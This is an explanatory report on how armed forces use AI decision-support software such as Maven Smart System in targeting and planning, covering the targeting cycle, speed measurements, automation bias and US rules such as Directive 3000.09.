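# Using AI for Fast Military Analysis While Keeping Moral and Strategic Decisions with People

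## What AI does in a headquarters and what people are meant to keep

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather and combine information and to offer assessments, targets or plans to a human decision-maker. Armed forces use these systems in their headquarters because sensors now collect far more than analysts can look at, and because a staff that understands a battle sooner than its opponent can act sooner. Commanders who adopt them usually promise that people will keep control of decisions, as Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, did in March 2026 when he wrote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of military AI for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, opens with that statement.

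The promise covers only the last step. Many people exercise a great deal of judgement before then, and we have to follow the work of a headquarters from the beginning to see which parts of that judgement software can take over.

### One target, from guidance to damage report

The targeting cycle is the repeated staff process of finding, checking, approving, striking and assessing targets. National versions differ. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several of them into four phases. The American version, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six, which overlap and loop back on one another. Suppose the target is a fuel depot behind enemy lines.

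The joint force commander (the officer in charge of all the services' forces in an operation) starts by stating objectives, priorities and limits, based on the aims that the President and the Secretary of Defense have set. Intelligence analysts then study the enemy's fuel supply as a system, from wells and refineries to pumping stations, and work out which parts matter most and which the enemy could easily replace. They open an electronic folder on the depot. If there is a high risk that they have mistaken its function, or that civilians also use it, the commander can have the intelligence agencies vet it. Vetting is optional because the agencies would be overwhelmed if they had to vet everything. A validation board checks the depot against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may shoot). If the depot passes, it goes on a target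 list, with or without restrictions. Hospitals, schools and embassies go on a separate no-strike list.

Targeting officers now work out how to hit the depot by matching weapons to its weak points. Trained staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a strike would do to civilians and civilian property. The staff then ranks the depot with other nominated targets in a single list and marks the point where aircraft and munitions will probably run out. A legal adviser, called a staff judge advocate in the US military, reviews the choice of targets and the forces assigned to them. The commander approves, changes or rejects the list. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

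The unit that will carry out the strike plans it in detail and confirms that the depot is still at the location recorded in the folder and still worth hitting. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, and staffs use their findings in the next round. For targets found during the current day, staffs use a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same general standards apply, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staffs may have less detailed knowledge of such a target at the time of the strike.

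### Writing the plan

Strikes serve a plan, which US Army staffs develop through the military decision-making process. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-making Process (MDMP)* sets out seven steps: the staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action (complete plans to put before the commander), war-games each, compares them, obtains the commander's choice and writes the order. According to the U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0* (2012), the commander drives this work, and the staff helps the commander understand the situation, decide and carry out the decision.

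The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns staffs that errors made early grow more troublesome as planning goes on. Summarising the situation is an early step, and it is the work that staffs most readily hand to software. If the first summary omits a fact, every course of action that follows will omit it too, and the commander will choose among plans that all share the same gap.

### Where the software enters

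Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision-support system by six functions, all of which it performs.

| Function | What the software does | Example in a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Connects sensor reports, imagery, logistics data, orders and even social media in one knowledge base | Analysts search one store instead of many |
| Generate | Produces information to suit each user's role | A fires officer, who directs artillery and missiles, sees likely threats in order of priority, with units able to engage them |
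| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A staff runs its checks in parallel or one after another |
| Automate | Carries out steps that follow from a decision | After a person approves, fire orders go to artillery units |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same picture, within their clearance | Allies receive a version cleared for release |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Nobody retypes coordinates into the artillery's own system |

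Only the second function looks like advice, but the others also affect decisions. The data the system takes in determines what evidence the staff will see. Whoever builds a workflow decides whether the legal adviser sees a target before the commander or at the same time. Automation removes the pause between approval and order, when someone might have reconsidered.

Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer, describes how a headquarters uses AI to find targets in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. A satellite passes over, and computer-vision algorithms search the image for launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. The detections appear at once on the whole staff's screens through a program called Maven Smart System. An artillery intelligence officer and imagery analysts vet them against three documents the commander has already approved: a list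 of the most valuable target types, standards for how good the information must be, and a table of how to attack each type of target. Detections that pass move to a digital workbench, where they are prioritized and sent to the guns or aircraft. The analysts also accept or reject individual detections, and developers use those decisions to improve the model. The commander has made many of the important choices in advance, and the officers at the screens apply them.

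Planning staffs have used AI more unevenly. Officers of a 101st Airborne Division brigade, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recount an exercise in which the staff talked through their plan for twenty minutes, software transcribed the discussion, and another tool turned the transcript into a first-draft order. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment at the Army's staff college that went further, using language models to help war-game courses of action. A second staff-college experiment, also described in Small Wars Journal, tested AI on mission analysis and found it strong on text-heavy tasks but still dependent on people for realism, graphics and final judgement.

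People in the Army disagree about whether AI should devise courses of action. One brigade that trained at Fort Polk in April 2026 found AI useful for several tasks but did not use it for this one. Large language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", an officer named Bell told reporters, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Meanwhile, Army researchers have built COA-GPT, an experimental program that generates courses of action. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* presents it as a way to shorten planning drastically. Bell's objection is about competence, and better models may remove it, but the question of who should frame the commander's options would remain.

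### Moral control and strategic control

Moral control means that people decide who may be harmed, how much harm is acceptable and who answers for it. Many of these decisions fall under three rules of the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the facts change.

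In the fuel depot example, distinction depends on whether the depot supplies tanks, the town's ambulances, or both. Precaution might mean striking at night, when the civilian workers have gone home. Software can help with either by monitoring traffic and counting who comes and goes. Proportionality is harder to hand over because "excessive" has no unit of measurement. A program can estimate that a strike would kill four civilians and cut fuel deliveries by a fifth, but the law gives no formula for weighing the deaths against the lost fuel. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, warns that decision-support tools may reduce proportionality to a numerical computation and push legal and ethical reasoning aside. American doctrine already guards against this on paper. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out using a mechanistic or numeric process alone to decide on a strike that endangers civilians,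 and they treat the collateral damage estimate as information for the commander.

Strategic control is human control over the aims of force, escalation, and starting and stopping a war. In the targeting cycle, political leaders exercise it mainly through the guidance they send down the chain of command and the sensitive targets that are referred back up to them. Blanchard and Bruun judge that using AI to shape those aims is probably still more aspiration than fact, though they add that AI in strategic war games may influence them indirectly.

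Leaders can also lose strategic control through decisions made at lower levels. Strikes on a series of radar stations may each be lawful and useful but together convince an enemy that a limited war has become unlimited. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have planners consider a strike's diplomatic consequences and the cost of repairs after the war, which a ranking by military value would miss unless someone had included them. Ending a war similarly requires someone to judge whether its aims have been met or are no longer worth fighting for, and a steady supply of new targets does not help answer either question.

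### The same list as analysis and as decision

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example of a target moving through such a system. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate. A targeting analyst picks a target and requests ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst has the system generate new options using nearby weapons. The only suitable munition has a larger blast radius, so the analyst, the commander and the legal officer must weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians.

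Suppose two officers receive that list. The first opens the sources behind the top entry, notices that two of the three reports derive from the same intercept, checks the date of the satellite image, and looks at what the system ranked just below the cutoff and why. She then decides whether to approve the entry. The second officer reads the name, the confidence level and the casualty figure, finds nothing alarming and approves. The first officer used the list as analysis. For the second, the system acted as what could be called a decision agent, an AI system whose output settles what happens, either because it acts itself or because people approve its output without judging it themselves. The software is the same in both cases, and if both officers approve the entry, a log that records only approvals would not show the difference.

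Blanchard and Bruun describe the second officer as a "passive approver" and trace the danger to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. For this reason, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, object to the word "support", which assumes that the software strengthens the person's role. Rosen and Anderson-Samways go further, arguing that these systems structure the choice before any human is involved. Even the careful officer tests only what the ranking presents to her. Much of the dispute over Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected fighters, is about which of the two officers its users resembled.

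The second officer has defenders. People routinely rely on instruments without checking each reading, and an officer who overrules a well-tested system on a hunch may kill more civilians than one who defers to it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points to a philosophical defence of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions. On this view, the important judgements are made by whoever tested the system and set its standards, and a signature on every target adds little. This is a serious argument, but it depends on that work being done well. If it was not, the only safeguard left is a weak one, the officer's signature.

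### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate sorts military AI by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can step in. The terms come from the argument over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. They describe modes of operation better than machines. Blanchard and Bruun note, for example, that the American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

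The labels record who controls the system, not whether anyone exercised judgement. Both officers with the ranked list were in the loop. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders hope firing units will one day make a thousand high-quality decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss targets as well as to select them. A human would be in the loop whether one officer made all the decisions, with 3.6 seconds for each, or twenty officers shared them, with 72 seconds for each.

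Conversely, a commander who limits an automatic system to incoming missiles over a stretch of empty sea for one hour may have thought harder about who could get hurt than an officer who approves targets all day. A single process can also fit several labels. In the satellite example, people approve each strike, but no one approves leaving out the objects the algorithm failed to detect. Many states therefore prefer the standard of meaningful human control, which requires that people really understand and influence a use of force. This standard is closer to what matters than the labels are, but it is much harder to verify.

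### From air defence to language models

Computers advised commanders long before machine learning. Wood and colleagues date decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on complex decision trees. In the 1980s the United States fielded two air defence systems, Patriot on land and Aegis at sea, whose rule-based "expert systems" could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on. Nadibaidze and colleagues explain that such rules give the same output for the same input. Patriot batteries still shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003, but engineers can read rules of this kind, so investigators could inspect the logic. Systems that learn from data can recognise things nobody could write a rule for, such as a half-hidden launcher seen from orbit, but it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output.

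Project Maven brought such systems into American targeting. In 2017 Bob Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to bring machine learning into military operations and put Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge. Cukor wanted to tie intelligence more closely to operations, and Probasco recounts that he found a partner in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers and software companies developed Maven Smart System together in 90-day cycles, each timed to an exercise. When soldiers saw an algorithm do worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an example of the basic pattern from the summer of 2020. The program scanned satellite images and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket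 launcher. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the corps' first experiment that August did not go especially well. But by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting, and a cell of about 20 people was doing work that had once taken some 2,000.

Language models came next. An officer can use them to question a database in plain English and to draft the briefing. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a target, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of Maven Smart System. Adoption has outpaced research on the users. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the true effect of generative AI on human thinking and decision-making in these settings is unexplored.

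By early 2026 every American combatant command, the top-level headquarters that direct US operations, had licences for Maven Smart System, which had reached 20,000 active users in 2025. CSET notes that the Pentagon has decided to make Maven a formal program of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget. Press reports describe it as key to the pace of American strikes in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. NATO bought an AI-enabled warfighting system in 2025. Ukraine has adopted Delta, Israel has adopted Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with decision support at the tactical and strategic levels. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who list these cases, rely on journalists and outside researchers for the foreign ones, so the public record of how officers in those countries use the software remains limited.

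## Measuring the speed AI adds

Armed forces adopted these systems largely for speed, but the public figures on speed measure different things. Some give the number of staff, some the number of targets struck, and others the time taken by a single step of planning. To know what it has gained, a headquarters has to time the whole process, from the commander's question to the order, with and without the software. It also has to find out how its staff used the time saved.

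### A twelve-hour process

Suppose a headquarters needs 12 hours to reach a decision and send it out. Analysts work for 8 hours, the commander and senior staff deliberate for 3, and transmitting the orders takes 1. The headquarters then buys software that makes the analysis 20 times faster.

| Step | Time before | Share before | Time after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 8 h | 67% | 0.4 h | 9% |
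| Deliberation | 3 h | 25% | 3 h | 68% |
| Transmission | 1 h | 8% | 1 h | 23% |
| Total | 12 h | 100% | 4.4 h | 100% |

Making one step 20 times as fast has made the whole process only 2.7 times as fast. Amdahl's law describes this limit. If a step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times as fast. Here *p* is two-thirds, so even instant analysis would only triple the speed.

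Further time savings now have to come mainly from the human steps. Software that analysed 100 times faster instead of 20 would save another 19 minutes, while halving the deliberation would save an hour and a half. A staff officer ordered to speed things up will therefore look at the deliberation, even if nobody thinks the commander takes too long. Each step that a force automates makes the remaining human steps look like the delay. "Automation momentum", a phrase from a NATO white paper, is a good name for this effect.

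Unlike in the example, steps in real headquarters overlap, and staff do some of their thinking while they analyse, though how much is unclear. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an interview in which Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. At those proportions, the 8 hours in the example would include about 14 minutes of analysis, so the 24 minutes that remain would leave room for more thinking than before. But Cukor was making a point, not reporting a time study, and analysts who gather their own data may learn which sources to distrust.

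A headquarters can replace such guesses with a log. For some weeks before the software arrives, staff record when each step starts and ends, how much of that time is waiting, how many people take part and how many products later need correcting. They then keep the same log while using the software on similar problems. Some work will have no baseline because nobody did it before. For example, the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

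The log should also cover the steps after the order, because the delay may move to one of them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that Maven has sped up the Army's artillery so much that units will quickly run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven is 20 people doing the work of 2,000. The larger number comes from the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 Iraq war. According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps matched that cell's performance in exercises that began with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. This was not a controlled test, because the 2003 cell faced a real enemy who could move, hide and shoot back, and satellites and networks improved over the two decades between the cells. Sources also differ on the date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the achievement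 in 2022, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

If the two cells did equal work, each person in the later one did about 100 times as much. This does not mean that any decision arrived 100 times sooner. To measure how much of the gain came from the software, the Army would have to give the same 20 people similar targets with and without Maven.

According to CSIS, an unnamed intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold gain. Outsiders do not know which steps the official meant, so they cannot work out how much faster a whole targeting cycle becomes.

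### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Cooper described the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. These comparisons are hard to reconcile if both refer to strikes, but they may be based on different measures.

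The pace also fell after the first day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose confirmed the declaration was authentic in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. If 1,000 of those targets were hit on the first day, the next three days averaged about 330 each. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS finding that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which works out to about 340 a day.

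The rate most likely dropped because planners had spent months preparing the first day's targets. If so, the later rate is a better measure of how fast the force can find and process new targets, although it also depends on aircraft, munitions and how many worthwhile targets remain. The monitoring group Airwars found a similar pattern in Lebanon in September 2024, when Israel reported hitting more than 1,600 targets on the first day of an escalated campaign, then slowed sharply. Airwars judges the Iran campaign much faster than any other recent American air war, but warns that such comparisons are imperfect because militaries release different kinds of information.

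None of these counts measures AI's contribution separately. Officials say Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds the system, declined to discuss its performance with Al-Monitor.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The best public estimate of how much AI could speed up a single process covers the joint air tasking cycle, in which American planners turn a commander's guidance into one day's air missions. The cycle takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. Two CSET researchers, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, examined what AI could do at each stage. One of them watched the 72-hour wait frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

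| Stage | Hours before the missions start | Work | Expected effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's aims into direction for air forces | No estimate |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Build and rank the target list | Significantly faster, judging by the Army's experience with Maven |
| Weaponeering | Within 48 to 18 | Choose weapons for each target | Quicker access to data, but experienced people still choose |
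| Allocation | Within 48 to 18 | Assign aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers | A few hours instead of 12 to 18 |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | Write the detailed orders | Only the time people need to review and approve |

Allocation offers the clearest time saving because parcel companies solve a similar problem every day when they deliver many packages to many addresses with a limited fleet. Software could produce a schedule in minutes, so allocation would take a few hours, mostly for review and revision. If "a few" means three, and nothing else changed, the whole cycle would fall from 72 hours to between 57 and 63.

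These are forecasts about software that does not yet exist. The researchers expect data to be the main obstacle, because much of it sits in spreadsheets and slides that individual units keep in their own formats. They also expect benefits besides saving time. Planners now lock the target list 36 hours ahead because one late addition can force changes throughout the plan. Software could work through those changes and offer options. A shared database would also reduce the risk that someone plans a strike from an old list after colleagues have moved the target to the no-strike list.

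### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning software against people in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams build tools in about two weeks, then battle managers try them on invented problems. Battle managers are the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, in summer 2025, AI sped up planning sevenfold without adding errors. It released more detail on the next two experiments.

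| | People alone | AI tools | How many results were usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2: choose weapons for given targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Tools on par with people overall; one tool reached 70% |
| DASH-3: build full courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48%; best tool 97% |

Reporters heard the times for the DASH-2 experiment from Major General Robert Claude at a conference. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares plans per second and finds a 400-fold difference between machines and people. Comparing only the time to finish gives a 120-fold difference. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says that the machines generated 30 times more options than people in the same experiment.

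The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* notes that Claude was more cautious than the press release. He said that some of the machine's plans would not work and that the faults were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. Such faults take time and expertise to find. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of those were valid, 90 of every 300 would be faulty, and someone would have to find them. A more useful measure would be the time a crew needs to reach a plan it has checked and is willing to carry out.

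The DASH-3 results are better evidence because they cover quality as well as speed. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, against 48 percent for people. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, explained the gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new material and an hour under stress, and people forgot details that the software retained. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

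Under these conditions, the test compared the best of several well-prepared tools with people outside their usual work. The result still has some value, because a real war could easily bring unfamiliar problems and tired staff. A fairer test would give experienced joint planners the same cleaned-up data. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If all 13 took equal time, making this step instant would shorten the process by less than 8 percent.

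In May 2026, an Air Force experiment called MASH combined several steps, using software to suggest actions against a target, match weapons to those actions and build the supporting plan. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team first needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and a week later completed five or six in the same time. The team had a week's practice in between, so practice may explain some of the gain. The latest DASH experiment measured runs with and without AI tools, but Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no times or viability rates for either.

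### Does the slower side lose?

People who want fewer human steps usually argue from competition. Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. War consists of contests in which the side that acts first gains an advantage.
2. AI lets a force act sooner without making its decisions much worse.
3. Some adversary will use AI this way and will not wait for human approval.
4. Once software has sped up everything else, human judgement is what slows a force down.

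A force that insists on human judgement at every decision will therefore lose to one that does not.

The first premise, that deciding faster gives a military advantage, is an old one. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat as a race to observe, orient, decide and act, in which small leads can add up. A headquarters that takes 4 hours to decide can make three decisions in the time an opponent that takes 12 hours makes one. Al-Monitor reported that a speaker at a Palantir event went further, saying that cutting the process from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

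The Iran war gives that claim little support. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nearly nine months after the first strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war cannot settle the matter, and a slower campaign might have gone worse. But the claim is much stronger for a duel between two artillery batteries than for a whole war.

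DASH gives the second premise some support, at least for planning, and later tools will probably do better. The third premise rests partly on unsupported claims. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI. His example was a weapon that fires when its sensor detects movement, which is weak evidence of how those countries run their headquarters. It is still prudent to assume that an adversary will try replacing people with AI. Such an adversary would be faster, but it would also waste munitions on false targets and might start fights it did not want.

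The fourth premise is true inside the twelve-hour headquarters but less true of a whole operation, which also takes time to fly aircraft and deliver ammunition. If the bombers cannot take off until the evening, cutting an hour of deliberation does not make them leave any sooner.

Even if we accept all four premises, the conclusion holds only where minutes matter, and even there people can exercise their judgement beforehand by setting limits, as the commander did with the stretch of empty sea. The most sensible argument against having people approve each decision is that, where there really is a race, such limits may protect people better than hurried approval.

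### Which decisions are races

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, separate two reasons why an officer may be short of time. Time may be inherently scarce, as in a nuclear attack, where a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Superiors may also create the shortage. The paper's example is Gaza, where Israeli journalists reported that automation had raised the production of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. An officer told the journalists that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

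For any deadline, then, a headquarters can ask what would change on the battlefield if the decision came an hour later. A mobile launcher might drive away, but a fuel depot would still be there. General Franks's problem in Iraq fell between these two cases. Many of his targets were stationary, but his priorities had changed, and three or four days was a long time to wait.

Suppose software flags 100 mobile launchers, and 10 of them are really barns. A ten-minute check would spare five of the barns, but 36 of the 90 real launchers would leave in the meantime. If the software flagged 100 fuel depots and made the same ten errors, the check would spare five barns without losing any depots, so there would be no reason to skip it. With the launchers, someone has to weigh the people whom the 36 escaped launchers might kill against the people who might be in the five barns. A commander can make that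 moral judgement before the battle by deciding which kinds of target need the check.

Making more decisions in the same time also produces more errors if the error rate stays the same. At a 3 percent error rate, 100 decisions include three mistakes and 1,000 include thirty. A faster process leaves later staff less time to notice an early mistake, such as the faulty historical data that RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes as the apparent cause of the American strike on a school in Minab. A fast wrong decision does the most damage when nobody can reverse it, and is hardest to excuse when waiting would have done little harm.

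### Giving the time back

In the twelve-hour example, the software frees 7.6 hours. If the headquarters still takes twelve hours, the commander could deliberate for 10.6 hours instead of 3. If it has to decide in 6 hours, the commander would still have 4.6 hours, about 50% more than before. A force can therefore decide faster and also give its commander more time to deliberate, provided it does not use all the saved time to speed up the decision.

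Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make the same point about ammunition planning, where staff could use the saved time to respond sooner or to review plans and explore alternatives. Staff can also use the time to examine evidence they would once have ignored. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces had left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts.

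Checking the software's output uses some of the time it saves. Amoroso and colleagues argue that in nuclear early warning, checking could take as much time as the AI saved, or more. The margin is much wider in the twelve-hour process, where even two hours of checking would leave 5.6 hours to spare.

The greater risk is that the saved time goes into making more decisions. The squadron commander who hosts the DASH experiments told SIGNAL Media that "the number of decisions available is great" and that they come faster and faster. Army leaders also hope for a thousand decisions an hour. The public figures on Maven and DASH cover targets, plans and staff, but not how long officers spent weighing a decision before and after the software arrived. A headquarters that wants to keep deliberation has to measure the time spent on it, set a minimum for each kind of decision, and require commanders to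 explain going below it.

Leaders may also respond to the time AI saves by cutting staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that software that moves and summarises information well may lead them to underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgements still need. AI does not speed up every step equally, and a staff sized for the fastest steps will be too small for the slow ones. It will also be less able to cope if the software fails, because 20 people cannot do by hand the work that once took 2,000.

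## Finding out what law and policy require

Before a headquarters gives software any of this work, someone on the staff has to find out which rules apply. The law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement bind commanders whatever tools they use. Rules written specifically for military AI are less complete. The best-known American one covers weapons but not most of the software described so far. In 2026 the President ordered an update to it, and committees in both houses of Congress drafted their own changes.

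### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires developers to design weapons that have autonomous functions so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

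An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, whereas a semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator can select the tank formation on a certain road, for example, but "any tank of this model" is too general to count as a selection.

| System | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| A drone that searches an area and attacks whatever it classifies as a launcher | Testing, legal review, and approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding |
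| A ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Testing and legal review, but no senior approval |
| A missile that homes in on a tank formation picked by an operator | Testing and legal review, but no senior approval |
| Headquarters software that ranks 200 buildings for attack | Nothing, because it is not a weapon system |

Senior officials review a weapon before development and again before fielding, and three of them must agree each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they verify that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask the operator if it cannot. They also check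 that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section drafted in Congress, would make reporting these waivers a requirement of federal law.

The testing requirement is broader than the senior review and also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must use realistic conditions and an adversary who adapts. The directive lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure, so testing only the algorithm would not satisfy it. Significant changes to a weapon require new tests.

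### The same function on a server

Under the directive's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon's functions can include identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and prioritising the ones selected. If software does this inside a weapon, the developers must test it against decoys and jamming and show that trained operators understand its displays. The directive does not apply to similar software that runs on a server in a headquarters and sends coordinates to a dozen different weapons.

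Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to a presumption that decision support leaves human judgement intact because it only shapes the use of force. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the National Defense University, also calls the directive's scope insufficient for current AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close the gap by defining the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

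Software outside the directive is still subject to other rules. Targeting doctrine applies to any strike, however the staff found the target. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which cover the department's AI capabilities in general, call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This includes auditable methods and staff with an appropriate understanding of the technology. But the principles don't require three named officials to sign, as the directive does, and it is much easier to show that a signature is missing than that someone didn't understand the technology well enough.

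Official statements can also make the directive sound stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action.

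### What changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the strategy's heading on responsible AI: "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause limits what a supplier can forbid but doesn't specify how closely military staff must examine a target list.

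President Trump then signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds that the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews. It also gave agencies 120 days to develop standard methods for testing high-security AI systems and a curriculum on what AI can and cannot do.

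The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one outsiders can read. Small Wars Journal predicted that a revision might relax the rules for lower-risk systems and retain human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal ones. The 2023 text has no general requirement of that kind, so anyone who wants one would have to get the drafters to add it. Bloomberg has also reported a revision of classified targeting doctrine. A staff officer with the right clearance should read that doctrine first, since it may contain more about target lists than any public document.

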